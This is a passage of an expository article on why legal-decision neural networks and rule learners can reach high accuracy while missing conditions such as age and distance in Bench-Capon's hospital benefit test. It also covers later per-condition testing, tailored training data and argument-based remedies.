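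So the networks had probably not fully learned the four easier conditions either. They may have rejected claimants who had far too much capital, or hardly any contributions, while accepting those who narrowly failed a condition. In type A data, someone with £3,200 in the bank usually fails on other grounds too, so a network could get the exact limit wrong with little loss of accuracy.

If the network with one hidden layer got all the valid claims right, it must have approved about 55% of the claims that should have been refused. The same network made 15 mistakes in 2,000 cases on the original test.

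### Retraining on single-failure refusals

Bench-Capon next trained networks of the same three designs on type B data. The new training set again had 1,200 valid claims and 1,200 refusals, with 200 refusals for each condition, but each refused claimant met the other five conditions. It therefore included 200 claimants who failed on age alone, compared with about six in the previous set.

The network with three hidden layers did not converge this time and never got much above 80%. The other two did well on both tests:

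| Hidden layers | Trained on A, tested on A | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A | Trained on B, tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.25% | 72.25% | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| 2 | 98.90% | 76.67% | 99.00% | 98.08% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 74.33% | did not converge | did not converge |

The response curves also improved. The output now rose from near 0 to near 1 as age increased, much more steeply than before, and the gap between men and women was the correct five years. But the network accepted women from about 45 and men from about 50, both 15 years too early.

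The network had also learned that distance has opposite effects on entitlement for in-patients and out-patients. As distance increased, the output for in-patients fell at close to 50 miles, the correct threshold. The output for out-patients rose at about 40 miles, so the network would wrongly award the benefit to an out-patient who lived 45 miles from the hospital. Bench-Capon considered this acceptably close to the truth.

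Even the network with 12 hidden units learned the distance condition, at least roughly, once the training data made it necessary, so the size of the networks had not been the obstacle.

A score of 98% on the harder test is compatible with a 15-year mistake in the pensionable age, because only one type B claim in 12 is refused on grounds of age. If those claimants' ages are spread evenly from 0 up to the limit, about a quarter of them fall in the 15 years just below it. Paying all of them by mistake would lower the score by about two percentage points, which is close to what the networks lost. So even on a test designed to expose missing conditions, a network can get a high score with one condition badly wrong. Reporting the score for each condition separately would reveal the mistake.

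Bench-Capon did not explain why the ages came out so low. One possible reason is that the training data had far more claimants just above the limit than just below it. If ages were spread evenly, there would be about 30 successful claimants for each year of age above the limit, but only about three refused on age for each year below it. A curve that rises a little too early would therefore get far fewer claims wrong than one that rises a little too late. The small number of claims probably contributed too, since Steging and colleagues later got both ages right with 50,000 type B cases.

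### Why the score was no guide to the rationale

The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on type A claims after either kind of training. After the first kind it ignored age and distance, and after the second it took account of both. Someone with only the type A results could not have told the two versions apart. Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

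The type B test did separate them, by 72.25% to 97.91%. But Bench-Capon could build that test only because he knew all six conditions. Someone who did not know that age mattered would have no reason to generate claims that failed on age alone, or to plot a response curve for it. They might discover the four conditions the network had learned and mistake them for the whole rule.

Looking at the weights did not solve this problem. From the raw weights, sex did not appear to matter more than some of the noise features. Bench-Capon found the effect of sex only because he already knew that it should change the effect of age. Training a network in reverse, from outcomes to facts, worked somewhat better but also failed to reveal how facts combine.

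Verheij (2020), in *Artificial intelligence as law*, illustrates the gap between accuracy and reasons with an imaginary machine for predicting verdicts in Dutch criminal courts. The machine has one button and always answers that the suspect is guilty as charged. Official statistics show that it would be right in 91 out of 100 cases, yet it offers no help in deciding whether anyone is guilty. Bench-Capon's networks were much better because they responded to several relevant facts. This also makes their flaws harder to notice, since a network that correctly refuses unmarried, absent and wealthy claimants could easily be mistaken for one that applies the whole rule.

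How much this matters depends on what the developer knows about the law. A benefits office has the statute and can test a network on each condition in it. Bench-Capon accepted that even a partial understanding of the law would help a developer choose training cases and check the result, but he argued that relying on that understanding gives up the main attraction of neural networks. Building a network this way starts to resemble the older method of writing, testing and refining rules.

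He also warned against expecting networks to succeed in law as they had with speech and images. In those fields, he argued, the inputs are all of one kind and contribute to the answer in broadly similar ways. Legal facts are more varied, and one fact can change the significance of another. The retrained networks handled this to some extent, so it is a reason to be careful about the training data rather than proof that networks cannot learn such conditions.

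### Which training set real claims resemble

Whether a network trained on real claims would miss conditions depends on how those claims tend to fail. Bench-Capon suggested that real claims might look more like type B data. People are unlikely to apply for a benefit unless they think they have some chance of getting it. Those who are refused should therefore fail one or two conditions rather than most of them, often narrowly. For example, an applicant might be 58 or have £3,400 in savings.

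If so, real claims might be even more informative than his second training set, in which claimants who failed the age condition could be any age below the limit.

Bench-Capon did not regard the argument as conclusive, because it depends on claimants understanding the conditions to some extent. Another problem arises if they understand some conditions too well. Most people know the pensionable age, so perhaps nobody below it would apply, and the records would then lack the refusals a network needs to learn the age condition. Claimants might be less sure how the distance condition works and fail it often. Real data could therefore contain many single-failure cases for one condition and none for another, whereas both of Bench-Capon's training sets had 200 refusals aimed at each condition.

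The source of the records matters too. Bench-Capon later observed that legal disputes arise at the boundaries of concepts, since easy cases hardly need arguing. This suggests that appeals contain more near misses than first applications do. But he also noted that people tend to propose AI for routine, high-volume decisions, which are the ones that would supply a network with thousands of examples.

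Routine benefit decisions are often wrong, whereas the invented claims contained no errors. In *Argument Based Moderation of Benefit Assessment*, Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen describe very high error rates for welfare claims in the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom, and warn that these errors make the data harder to learn from. Bench-Capon cites Dutch research in which an error rate above 20% appeared typical. A 20% error rate would produce 480 wrong outcomes in a set of 2,400 decisions. A type A set of that size has only about 25 refusals that depend on age or distance, so the errors could easily obscure the evidence for those conditions.

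Random errors might partly cancel out in a larger set, but consistent errors would not. If officials regularly accepted women of 58, a network trained on their decisions would probably learn 58 as the limit.

It is therefore unclear how closely real claims resemble either training set. A developer would have to know the conditions to count how many refused claimants failed each one and met the rest.

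### Blurred limits and open texture

Bench-Capon gave no figures for the versions with blurred limits, so it is hard to judge how closely their results matched those for the sharp rule. But the explanation for the high scores does not depend on exact limits. If most refused claimants fail several conditions, a network can ignore one of them and still score well, whether pensionable age begins at exactly 60 or only around 60.

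Blurring a limit captures only part of what makes legal terms difficult. Verheij describes a 1967 Dutch case about a tower sign that read "The Netherlands disarm". A provincial landscape regulation appeared to prohibit the sign, but the Supreme Court treated it as an exercise of free speech and held that the regulation could not be enforced against it. The difficult step was deciding that a sign on a tower counted as speech.

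Bench-Capon's networks never had to take such a step, because their inputs already stated whether the claimant was the patient's spouse and whether she was absent from the country. In a real claim, an official might first have to decide whether a week abroad counts as absence. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, hold that any system must deal with open texture to handle cases that are not entirely straightforward. Hunter later objected that the 1993 experiment modelled only conditions that someone had already written down as rules. But even with the relevant facts already classified and every outcome correct, the networks missed at least two of the six conditions.

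## Later experiments that test one condition at a time

Bench-Capon judged what his networks had learned about age and distance by looking at response curves. Almost thirty years later, Steging and colleagues turned this check into a method that scores the network on each condition separately. A developer first measures the network's accuracy on ordinary cases and continues only if it is high enough to make the network worth examining. The developer then uses knowledge of the law to build a test set for each condition of interest, scores the network on each set, and compares its outputs with those the law requires.

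Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one part of a program at a time using inputs whose correct results they know. The method needs only a network's answers, so it works with any kind of model. But, as in 1993, someone must know a condition exists before they can test for it.

### Building a dedicated test set

To test the age condition, a program generates claimants who all meet the other five conditions. Only age and sex vary freely, so they alone decide whether a claimant is entitled. Steging and colleagues used ages in steps of five years, which gave 40 combinations of age and sex, and included each combination 1,000 times, for 40,000 claims. Claimants are entitled in 17 of the 40 combinations, so a network that always granted the benefit would score 42.5%, and one that always refused it would score 57.5%.

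The distance test set is the same size and varies only the distance and the patient type. Any policy that ignores the patient type, such as always granting, scores exactly 50% here. This is because the rule favours either in-patients or out-patients at each distance, but never both, so giving both the same answer is right for one and wrong for the other. A network that knows nothing about the condition can therefore score 50%, so that score is not evidence of partial knowledge.

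High scores can be misleading too. Suppose a network had learned the age limit of 60 but applied it to men as well as women. It would be wrong only about men of 60, so it would score 97.5% without having learned that sex matters. Steging and colleagues also plotted the networks' average output against age and distance, which reveals errors of this kind.

### Fifty repetitions of the 1993 experiment

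In their replication, Steging and colleagues kept the three network designs and the 52 noise features but used a current software library and training procedure. They repeated the process 50 times, generating new data each time, and averaged the results. They used training sets of 50,000 cases as well as sets of 2,400 to find out whether the original training sets had been too small.

The table combines the averages that Steging and colleagues published for the three designs. Where the designs differed, it gives the lowest and highest.

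| Training cases | Type A test | Type B test | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always grants) | 50% | 50% | 42.5% | 50% |
| 2,400 type A | 98.9–99.0% | 71.0–72.6% | 50.5–53.2% | 50.0–50.1% |
| 2,400 type B | 94.0–96.1% | 86.3–90.5% | 83.8–86.4% | 74.6–85.8% |
| 50,000 type A | 99.8% | 81.0–83.5% | 60.2–65.0% | 64.2–66.5% |
| 50,000 type B | 99.0–99.6% | 97.5–98.5% | 96.7–98.5% | 95.7–97.2% |

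With 2,400 type A cases, the networks again scored about 99% on ordinary claims and little more than 70% when each refusal depended on a single condition. On the distance test, they did no better than a network that always grants. Networks with one hidden layer averaged 50.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points across the 50 repetitions, so practically none of them had learned the condition. Scores on the age test were only slightly above the 42.5% for always granting. A network that refused children aged 5 and 10 and granted all other claims would score 52.5%.

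Type B training raised the age and distance scores to about 86% for the design with one hidden layer. That is about as good on age as Bench-Capon's retrained network, which accepted men and women 15 years too early and would have scored 85% on this test. The design with three hidden layers did worse, at 84% on age and 75% on distance. Its results also varied much more between repetitions, with a standard deviation of nine points on ordinary claims. Two complete failures among the 50 networks would be enough to produce that variation, and the 1993 network of the same design had failed to converge on type B data.

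Retraining lowered the new networks' accuracy on type A claims from 99% to between 94% and 96%. A developer who compared them by ordinary accuracy would therefore have chosen the ones that ignored distance. Bench-Capon's network with one hidden layer did equally well on type A claims after either kind of training. It is hard to say why the two experiments differ, because the 1993 paper does not fully describe the training.

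This drawback almost disappeared with 50,000 type B cases, and the networks did well on every test. Their average output rose at age 60 for women and 65 for men, so they had learned the effect of sex as well as age. But with 50,000 type A cases, the scores for age and distance rose only to between 60% and 67%. Replacing the 1,200 refusals in the small set had improved these two scores more than using twenty times as much type A data did.

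### How 99.8% can leave out two conditions

With the published feature ranges, only one random claimant in 71 meets all four of the easier conditions, so a network that knew nothing about age or distance could still do very well on type A claims. Refusals make up half of these claims, and the program aims a third of them at age or distance. The network would wrongly approve one in 71 of those and get everything else right:

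```
Accuracy = 1 − 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/71 ≈ 99.8%
```

This figure is a calculation, not a published result. The networks trained on 50,000 type A cases scored almost the same, between 99.78% and 99.80%. An ordinary test could therefore hardly have distinguished them from networks that had learned only the other four conditions.

The same calculation gives the number of training cases from which a network could learn the two harder conditions, age and distance. These are refusals where the claimant met the other four conditions. There are about six in a type A set of 2,400 cases, about 117 in a type A set of 50,000, 400 in a type B set of 2,400, and more than 8,000 in the large type B set. Average scores on the age test rise in the same order, from 52% to 63%, 85% and 98%, and so do those on the distance test. The total number of cases doesn't predict this order, since networks trained on the small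 type B set scored higher than those trained on the large type A set.

The networks that scored 99.8% seem to have learned the conditions other than age and distance only imperfectly. After training on 50,000 type A cases, the design with one hidden layer got 19% of type B claims wrong. Judging by its scores on the dedicated tests, age and distance account for about 12 of those 19 percentage points. The other seven must come mainly from claimants who failed only on marriage, absence, capital or contributions. These claimants make up a third of the test, so the network approved roughly a fifth of them. After training on 2,400 cases, it approved about a third. Steging and colleagues built dedicated sets only for age and distance, so we cannot tell from their results which of the other four conditions caused the errors.

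The networks therefore seem to have learned all six conditions to some extent, but none of them reliably. This fits an earlier finding by Steging, Schomaker and Verheij in *The XAI Paradox* that a network trained on several conditions at once does not learn each of them correctly, but instead learns "a completely different confounding structure" that still gives accurate outcomes.

Steging and colleagues have been inconsistent about which type of data real claims resemble. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, in which Steging, Renooij and Verheij apply the attribution methods SHAP and LIME to these networks, describes type A data as the most realistic because the program controls so little of the distribution. Yet in the replication they say that a benefit is typically denied for failing a single condition, which is closer to Bench-Capon's view that real claims look more like type B.

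### A benefit with only two conditions

The networks' trouble with age and distance might mean that these conditions are too hard for such small networks. To simplify the analysis, Steging and colleagues also tested a version of the benefit in which a claimant only had to be of pensionable age and live on the correct side of the 50-mile limit. They removed the noise features and the eight inputs that no longer mattered, leaving four inputs, and trained the same three network designs on 50,000 cases.

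The networks now learned both conditions easily, even from type A data. They scored between 99.7% and 99.9% on the age test, higher than a single age limit for both sexes could achieve. They scored about 98% on the distance test. Getting one patient type wrong at exactly 50 miles would lower the score by about 2.4 points, so most of the remaining errors may be at that limit. Training on type B data improved the distance scores slightly and barely changed the age scores.

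In this version, a claimant who is too young has a 50% chance of meeting the only other condition. A network that ignored age would therefore score 87.5% on type A claims. With six conditions, if a network applies the other five correctly, ignoring age lowers its score by only about 0.06 percentage points. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 refusals designed to fail on age as conditions are added to the rule, again calculated from the published feature ranges.

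| Other conditions in the rule | Refusals that fail on age alone |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Distance | 500 |
| Distance, marriage | 250 |
| Distance, marriage, absence | 125 |
| Distance, marriage, absence, capital | 37 |
| Distance, marriage, absence, capital, contributions | 7 |

The last two conditions interfere most with learning because random claimants usually fail them. So the number of other conditions matters less than how often the refused claimants fail them.

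The simplified version removed the noise features along with the four conditions, so its results alone cannot separate the effects of the two changes. But the networks trained on 50,000 type B cases learned both conditions well with all 64 inputs present, so noise was probably not the main obstacle.

### A real statute: Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues next applied the method to a real rule, though still with generated cases. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code determine when someone who commits a wrongful act must repair the damage. All ten features are yes-or-no facts, but the rule has exceptions, and one fact appears in two conditions:

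```
Duty to repair ⇔ damage ∧ causation ∧ imputable ∧ unlawful ∧ protected

imputable ⇔ fault ∨ answerable by law ∨ answerable by common opinion

unlawful  ⇔ breach of unwritten norm
            ∨ (breach of statutory duty ∧ ¬justified)
            ∨ (violation of a right ∧ ¬justified)

protected ⇔ ¬(breach of statutory duty ∧ ¬purpose)
```

An act is imputable to a person if it was her fault or if she is answerable for its cause on one of the other two grounds. "Purpose" means that the breached norm was meant to prevent this kind of damage. The published formulas swap the names "unlawful" and "imputable". The statute's wording, reproduced in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, and the sizes of the test sets both support the version above.

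Ten yes-or-no facts combine in 1,024 ways, and a duty to repair exists in 112 of them. A network can therefore be tested on every possible case, which nobody could do for the hospital benefit. After training on 5,000 cases that covered all the combinations, the networks with one and two hidden layers made no mistakes in any of the 50 repetitions. A network that had learned the rule would have to do at least this well. But every test case had also been in the training data, so a network that had only memorised the cases would have scored the same. Steging and colleagues note that a lookup table would probably work as well.

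Networks were then trained on sets of 500 cases, half with a duty to repair and half without, which contained about 35% of the possible combinations, or 362. That equals the 112 combinations with a duty plus 250 without one, so the networks had apparently seen every combination in which a duty exists and about a quarter of the 912 in which none does.

These networks still scored between 98% and 99% on an ordinary test. On the dedicated sets they scored 93% to 96% for unlawfulness and 91% to 94% for imputability. The imputability scores are not far above the 87.5% that a network would get by always finding a duty, since only 16 of the 128 cases in that set have the answer "no duty". In those 16 cases, someone has caused damage unlawfully but was not at fault and is not answerable on any other ground.

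Steging and colleagues report that the networks decided every case with a duty correctly, so all the mistakes must have been in the 16 cases without one. The accuracies then imply that the networks with one and three hidden layers got about 70% of those 16 cases wrong, and the network with two hidden layers about 45%. On the unlawfulness set, the corresponding error rates for lawful acts were between 13% and 22%.

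The training data probably explain the difference. An average set of 500 contained about 15 of the 56 combinations that fail on unlawfulness alone, but only four of the 16 that fail on imputability alone. Imputability rarely fails, because any one of three grounds is enough to establish it. A network that ignored imputability but applied every other condition correctly would score 99.1% on the ordinary test, slightly more than any of the three designs did. About 73% of the 16 combinations would be missing from an average training set, which is close to the share that two of the designs got wrong. Those networks may have learned the few examples in their training data without generalising to the rest.

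Steging and colleagues describe the failure as more severe. They report that the network with three hidden layers gave an average output of 0.875 for acts that were not imputable, where the correct output is 0, and they take this to mean that it decided 87.5% of these cases wrongly. This conflicts with their published accuracies. If an output above 0.5 counts as finding a duty, an average of 0.875 means that at least 75% of the outputs were above 0.5. The network could then have scored at most 90.6% on the imputability set, but its published score is 91.45%.

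The average for lawful acts doesn't fit either, but this one implies an accuracy higher than the published one. If the average output is 0.018, at most 3.6% of these cases can be wrong, so accuracy on the unlawfulness set should be at least 98.8%. The published accuracy is 92.96%. At least one number in each pair must be wrong, or the averages come from different networks. The value 0.875 equals the share of imputability cases with a duty, so it may be a copying error. In both sets of figures, the networks do worse on imputability than on unlawfulness. But the claim that they "largely ignored" imputability depends on the doubtful average, and if the accuracies are correct, it is too strong for the design with two hidden layers.

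### Later uses of the method and the data

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij later applied the method to generated cases about the right to a fair trial. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), they used generated tests with known answers to examine language models. These tests are puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying. For example, Alice says that the train is late, and Bob says that Alice is lying. The researchers tell the model to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying, so the pattern of accusations determines the answer. A program can vary the names, statements and number of witnesses, which makes it unlikely that a model has memorised the puzzle.

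In puzzles with a single chain of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, answered 54% correctly, while always answering yes would have scored 52%. In a version where several witnesses could accuse the first one, the correct answer was yes in only 9% of the puzzles, so always answering no would have scored 91%. As with imputability, the accuracy means little without the score from always giving the same answer. The seven models tested were all available by January 2025 and are now old. The puzzles also include the rule, so they test whether a model can apply a rule, not whether it can learn one from outcomes.

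Other researchers have used the hospital benefit without checking whether their method learned the benefit's conditions. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) tests a method that decides new cases by arguing from old ones, using the group's public set of 2,000 type A cases. It reports accuracies but leaves a thorough evaluation of the rationale out of scope.

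Programs that learn rules also miss conditions in these data. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* describes HeRo, a program from 2003 that searches cases for explicit rules with exceptions. Its rules for the benefit were highly accurate but left out the contributions condition. A different rule learner, tested in 2005, also had the most trouble with contributions. This condition is probably easier for a network, because a unit that adds up its inputs can count the paid years directly. A program that writes rules for refusal needs a separate rule for each pair of unpaid years, or ten in all. Which condition a system misses therefore seems to depend on the learning method as well as on the cases.

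## Changing the training material so that missed conditions are learned

A developer who finds that a network has missed a condition can change the training data. Bench-Capon did this in 1993 by retraining his networks on refused claims that failed only one condition, and Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021. In both experiments, a program could generate as many correct and complete cases as needed. Real records are scarcer and contain mistakes and gaps. Later studies tested tailored training data with these limitations. They also tried adding reasons to a few cases, searching the cases for explicit rules, and having two programs argue over each claim.

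### Tailored cases about the right to a fair trial

The 2023 experiment by Steging and colleagues concerns Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Legal experts helped break the article down into 32 yes-or-no factors, which combine into five issues. There is a violation only if all five issues are true, so the issues have the same role as the six conditions of the hospital benefit. Issue 1 depends on a single factor, and issues 2 and 4 each require three factors to hold together. Issues 3 and 5 are more complicated and use the other 25 factors.

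A program used this structure to invent cases, each with 32 factors and a verdict. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Train a network on 5,000 cases. Half are violations, and the rest fail at least one issue, usually several.
2. Test it on 5,000 new cases of the same kind.
3. Test it on five dedicated sets of 5,000 cases, one per issue, with that issue's factors set at random.
4. Train a new network on 5,000 tailored cases, in which every non-violation fails exactly one issue, and repeat the tests.

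Steging and colleagues ran all of this 100 times with fresh data and averaged the results. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), multiplied by 100:

```
MCC = 100 × (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))
```

TP and TN are the numbers of violations and non-violations that the network classifies correctly. FP is the number of non-violations it classifies as violations, and FN is the number of violations it misses. A perfect network scores 100, one that is always wrong scores −100, and guessing scores about 0.

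The MCC is useful because the dedicated sets are unbalanced. Only one random case in eight satisfies all three factors of issue 2, so a network that never predicted a violation would be right 87.5% of the time on the issue 2 set, but its MCC would be counted as 0. A tort-law network that got 11 of the 16 non-imputable cases wrong, and everything else right, would have an accuracy of 91% on the imputability set but an MCC of only 53.

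| Test set | Ordinary training | Tailored training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The network had trouble only with the two complicated issues, and tailored training removed about four fifths of the shortfall on them. Before tailoring, the problem was milder than in the hospital benefit. Tailoring also raised the score on ordinary cases, whereas in 2021 it had slightly lowered that score. On a balanced test, an MCC of 99.49 means about 13 mistakes in 5,000 cases, and 99.90 means two or three.

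### Few cases, wrong facts and missing facts

Steging and colleagues next varied the size of the training set from 10 cases to 40,000. Both kinds of network improved with more data, on the issues as well as on ordinary cases. The tailored network did better throughout, and its advantage was largest with few training cases, as is usual in law.

This comparison favours tailoring somewhat, because it gives both networks the same number of cases. A developer with real records can only select single-failure cases from them. If each untargeted condition fails half the time, a type A set of 2,400 benefit claims contains only about 38 refusals that fail exactly one condition. Keeping only those would discard 97% of the refusals, and the experiment does not test whether that would be worthwhile.

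To imitate inconsistent records, Steging and colleagues reversed a percentage of the factors in the training cases at random, but left the verdicts and the test cases unchanged. Both networks got worse as the share of wrong factors rose. The tailored network still outperformed the other with up to about 30% wrong factors on ordinary cases and up to about 40% on the dedicated sets. Near 50%, where the factors carry no information about the verdict, both networks failed completely.

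These are high levels of error. With 32 factors per case, reversing 5% of them puts at least one wrong fact into four cases out of five, and at 30% the average case has nearly ten. Steging and colleagues consider anything above 30% uncommon in practice. They conclude that tailoring helps regardless of the amount of inconsistency, but the gain disappears above certain levels. They also acknowledge that reversing verdicts, or groups of related facts, might be more realistic. The known error rates from welfare offices are for wrong decisions, so this experiment, which reversed individual facts, provides little evidence about their effect.

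To represent missing facts, they replaced a share of the factors with 0.5, halfway between no and yes. Scores fell as more facts went missing, but the tailored network scored higher than the other at every level below 100%, where neither had anything to learn from. They again chose the facts at random, whereas in a real file, unrecorded facts are more likely to be ones that did not matter.

### Adding reasons to a few cases

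One can also tell the learner why some cases came out as they did, instead of changing which cases it receives. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, tried this on 2,400 claims for the hospital benefit, using 1,680 for learning and 720 for testing. Their learner was an extended version of CN2, a program that searches for if-then rules, rather than a neural network.

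They explain the idea with a bank that approves credit for Mrs Brown, who is rich and blond but does not pay regularly. CN2 can explain her approval with any rule whose conditions she meets, including "if the customer is blond, approve". If an expert adds the argument that she got credit because she is rich, at least one rule that covers her must include being rich as a condition, so the rule about blond hair is no longer enough on its own. The expert only has to give the reason in her case, not claim that all rich customers get credit.

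Without any arguments, CN2 produced six rules for refusing the hospital benefit and scored 99%. Four were right or nearly right: capital above £2,900, age 59 or below, absence, and not being married to the patient. The fifth refused claimants who had not paid in the second and fourth contribution years, one of the ten pairs of unpaid years that should lead to refusal. The sixth, which refused everyone over 89, was spurious, and none of the rules used distance.

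The program then found the training claim it most often got wrong when trained on part of the training data and tested on the rest. An expert explained that claim's outcome, CN2 learned again, and the cycle repeated until no such claim was left. Možina and colleagues count seven explained claims, although the steps they describe add up to six. After the expert explained one claim by saying that an in-patient's spouse lived too far away, CN2 dropped the spurious rule about age and learned a rule about in-patients and distance. An explanation about an out-patient led it to learn the other half of the distance condition. Both rules put the limit at 735, but the correct value in this version of the data was 750.

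The final rules scored 99.8%, with one mistake in 720 claims, but the contributions condition was still far from complete. Under the published rules, a claimant who missed exactly two years would wrongly receive the benefit for eight of the ten possible pairs of years. This could hardly lower the score, because only about two of the 720 claims would have failed on contributions alone.

The rules also ignored sex, so men would have qualified at 60. Možina and colleagues point out that every refused man between 60 and 65 in the learning data failed some other condition too, so this is the same gap as the missing row in the two-condition table. By the same arithmetic as before, only about one type A set in four would contain a man of that age who failed on age alone. The expert could not be questioned about sex, because the procedure selects only claims that the program gets wrong, and ignoring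 sex caused no errors.

The comparison with CN2's first attempt shows that seven explanations can supply information that 1,680 outcomes did not. Možina and colleagues say that other learning methods could be extended to accept arguments, but they tested only CN2, so their experiment doesn't show whether a neural network would use the explanations equally well.

### Searching the cases for rules

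Bench-Capon and colleagues had already searched 1,200 of the benefit claims for association rules of the form "claims with these features usually have this outcome". A rule's confidence is the share of claims with those features that have that outcome. The method accepts only yes-or-no features, so they used their knowledge of the law to divide age, capital and distance into ranges. They also left out the noise features.

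The search found with 100% confidence that claimants under 60 are refused and that in-patients' spouses who live far away are refused. It missed the matching rule for out-patients' spouses who live nearby, because the method links only features that are present, and "near" and "out-patient" appeared in the data as the absence of "far" and "in-patient".

In *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain*, Johnston and Governatori used HeRO, the program that searches for rules with exceptions. It starts with no rules and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the number of cases decided correctly. It too needed yes-or-no features, so its input already contained the correct limits for age and capital. HeRO produced a default rule that grants the benefit, along with five exceptions covering marriage, absence, age, capital and half of the distance condition.

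These rules scored 99.8% even though they left out the contributions condition. On claims that each fail a single condition, HeRO scored 82%, while the best of the 1993 networks scored about 77%. The distance exception, as printed, refuses in-patients' spouses who live near the hospital, which is the reverse of the law. This is probably a labelling mistake, because the printed rule would wrongly refuse about half of all valid claimants and so could not have scored 99.8%.

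Neither search recovered the whole rule, but their output is easier to check than a trained network. Anyone who knows the benefit can read five exceptions and notice that none mentions contributions. Johnston and Governatori suggest adding a missing rule by hand when the results are poor and someone suspects that it exists.

### Two programs that argue from different records

In *Arguing From Experience to Classifying Noisy Data*, Wardeh, Coenen and Bench-Capon gave each of two programs half of the 1,680 training claims. To decide a new claim, one program proposes an outcome and supports it with an association rule from its own records. The other can answer with a rule for the opposite outcome, or add a fact about the claimant that lowers the first rule's confidence. For instance, a rule that married claimants usually qualify has much lower confidence for those who also have £8,000 in the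 bank. The decision is the outcome supported by the surviving argument.

Wardeh and colleagues were mainly interested in wrong decisions in the training data. Following Možina and colleagues, they replaced a percentage of the training outcomes with random ones. Since a random replacement is correct half the time, the share of wrong outcomes should be about half the stated noise level. They describe the replacement ambiguously, but in a second experiment they got 94% accuracy at a noise level of 50%, which would be impossible if half the outcomes had been wrong.

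| Outcomes replaced | Outcomes actually wrong | CN2 | CN2 with arguments | Two programs | Simple decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 97.1% | 96.4% |

Arguments helped CN2 at every noise level, but not enough to make it robust to noise. The last row applies if a fifth of decisions are wrong, as Dutch research found for one kind of benefit, and it shows the arguments adding less than two percentage points. The two programs did much better, but so did an ordinary decision tree, which sorts claims by one feature after another. The argument between the programs therefore explains little of their lead over CN2. The settings may explain more. CN2 could base a rule on as few as two claims, so its rules could easily fit mistakes,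 while the two programs ignored any pattern found in fewer than 1% of their records.

Wardeh and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the programs took account of all six conditions.

Random errors are also easier to deal with than consistent ones. Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen (2009), in *PADUA*, simulated two offices that each make a consistent mistake in awarding a different invented benefit, which helps retired people with housing costs. One office paid men from age 60 instead of 65. The other extended an exception for members of the armed forces living abroad to merchant sailors and diplomats. A third of the decisions in each office's records were wrong. When two programs argued over cases, each using one office's records, the resulting decisions were right about 96% of the time if the first office's program argued for payment and 93% if the second's did.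 A decision tree trained on the combined records was also right 96% of the time.

The result depended on which office's program argued for payment, because a program can defend a mistake that its own records support. The program with the first office's records could often win payment for a man of 62, while the other could rarely find grounds for it. *PADUA* makes practical use of this by running each case twice, with each program taking a turn at arguing for payment. Both runs are wrong in only about one case in 300, so an expert could check just the cases where the runs disagree, roughly a fifth of the total. This method works without anyone knowing which condition an office misapplies, but it needs a second office that applies the condition correctly.

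The contributions condition caused trouble here too. This benefit required payments in three of the last five years, but one office had been counting payments over six. In one example, a man had paid in the third, fourth and sixth years, so he should have been refused. The programs treated each year as a separate fact, and after 30 moves they wrongly awarded him the benefit. They reached the correct decision only when they first decided whether he had paid enough contributions, a question somebody had to specify for them, and then argued about the benefit as a whole.

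### Whether the remedies are circular

These remedies can look circular because they rely on legal knowledge, which, as Bench-Capon objected in 1993, gives up the main attraction of learning from cases. In the Article 6 experiment, an extreme example, the program that generated the tailored cases contained the entire rule, and Steging and colleagues concede that using this rule directly would beat the network on accuracy, rationale and explainability.

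The remedies require different amounts of knowledge, however. To build a tailored set, a developer must have a list of the conditions and be able to tell which ones each case meets. She does not need to know which ones the network missed, since the tailored Article 6 cases treated all five issues alike. Argument-based learning requires less, because the program selects the puzzling claims and the expert explains only those.

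Možina and colleagues reply to this objection by saying that the knowledge is readily available, because decisions usually come with a justification, even if brief. Lawyers also tend to know the candidate conditions, since a statute lists them and a refusal letter often names the one that the claimant failed. But they may not know how officials apply a vague condition in practice, such as the age at which officials start to treat someone as "elderly". A network could learn that from cases while the lawyers make sure that the training data include refusals based on age alone.

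Their knowledge does not have to be exact either. In the search for association rules, Bench-Capon and colleagues deliberately put men of exactly 65 in the wrong age group. Rules for refusing men in that group then had a confidence of only about 76%, because ten of 13 such men had been refused. The other three were all 65, which revealed the correct age limit.

An incomplete list is a more serious problem than an inexact one. A developer can look for refused claimants who meet every condition on her list. Each was either refused by mistake or fails a condition she has overlooked. In correct type A data, about six of 2,400 claims would reveal a missing condition. But if officials wrongly refused a fifth of the 1,200 valid claimants, those six would be hidden among 240 others that look the same.

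The reply fails when the aim is to discover conditions that no lawyer would list. Možina and colleagues mention such uses as checking whether officials follow the legislation, finding the rule in an area left to discretion, and testing suspicions of systematic bias. If an office tended to refuse people who applied late in the year, nobody reading the statute would have a reason to create test cases about dates. The developer could still include every recorded fact, and the methods tested with the 52 noise features performed well despite them. But a learner may not use every fact it is given, just as CN2 neglected the sex feature.

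## Inspecting the trained network

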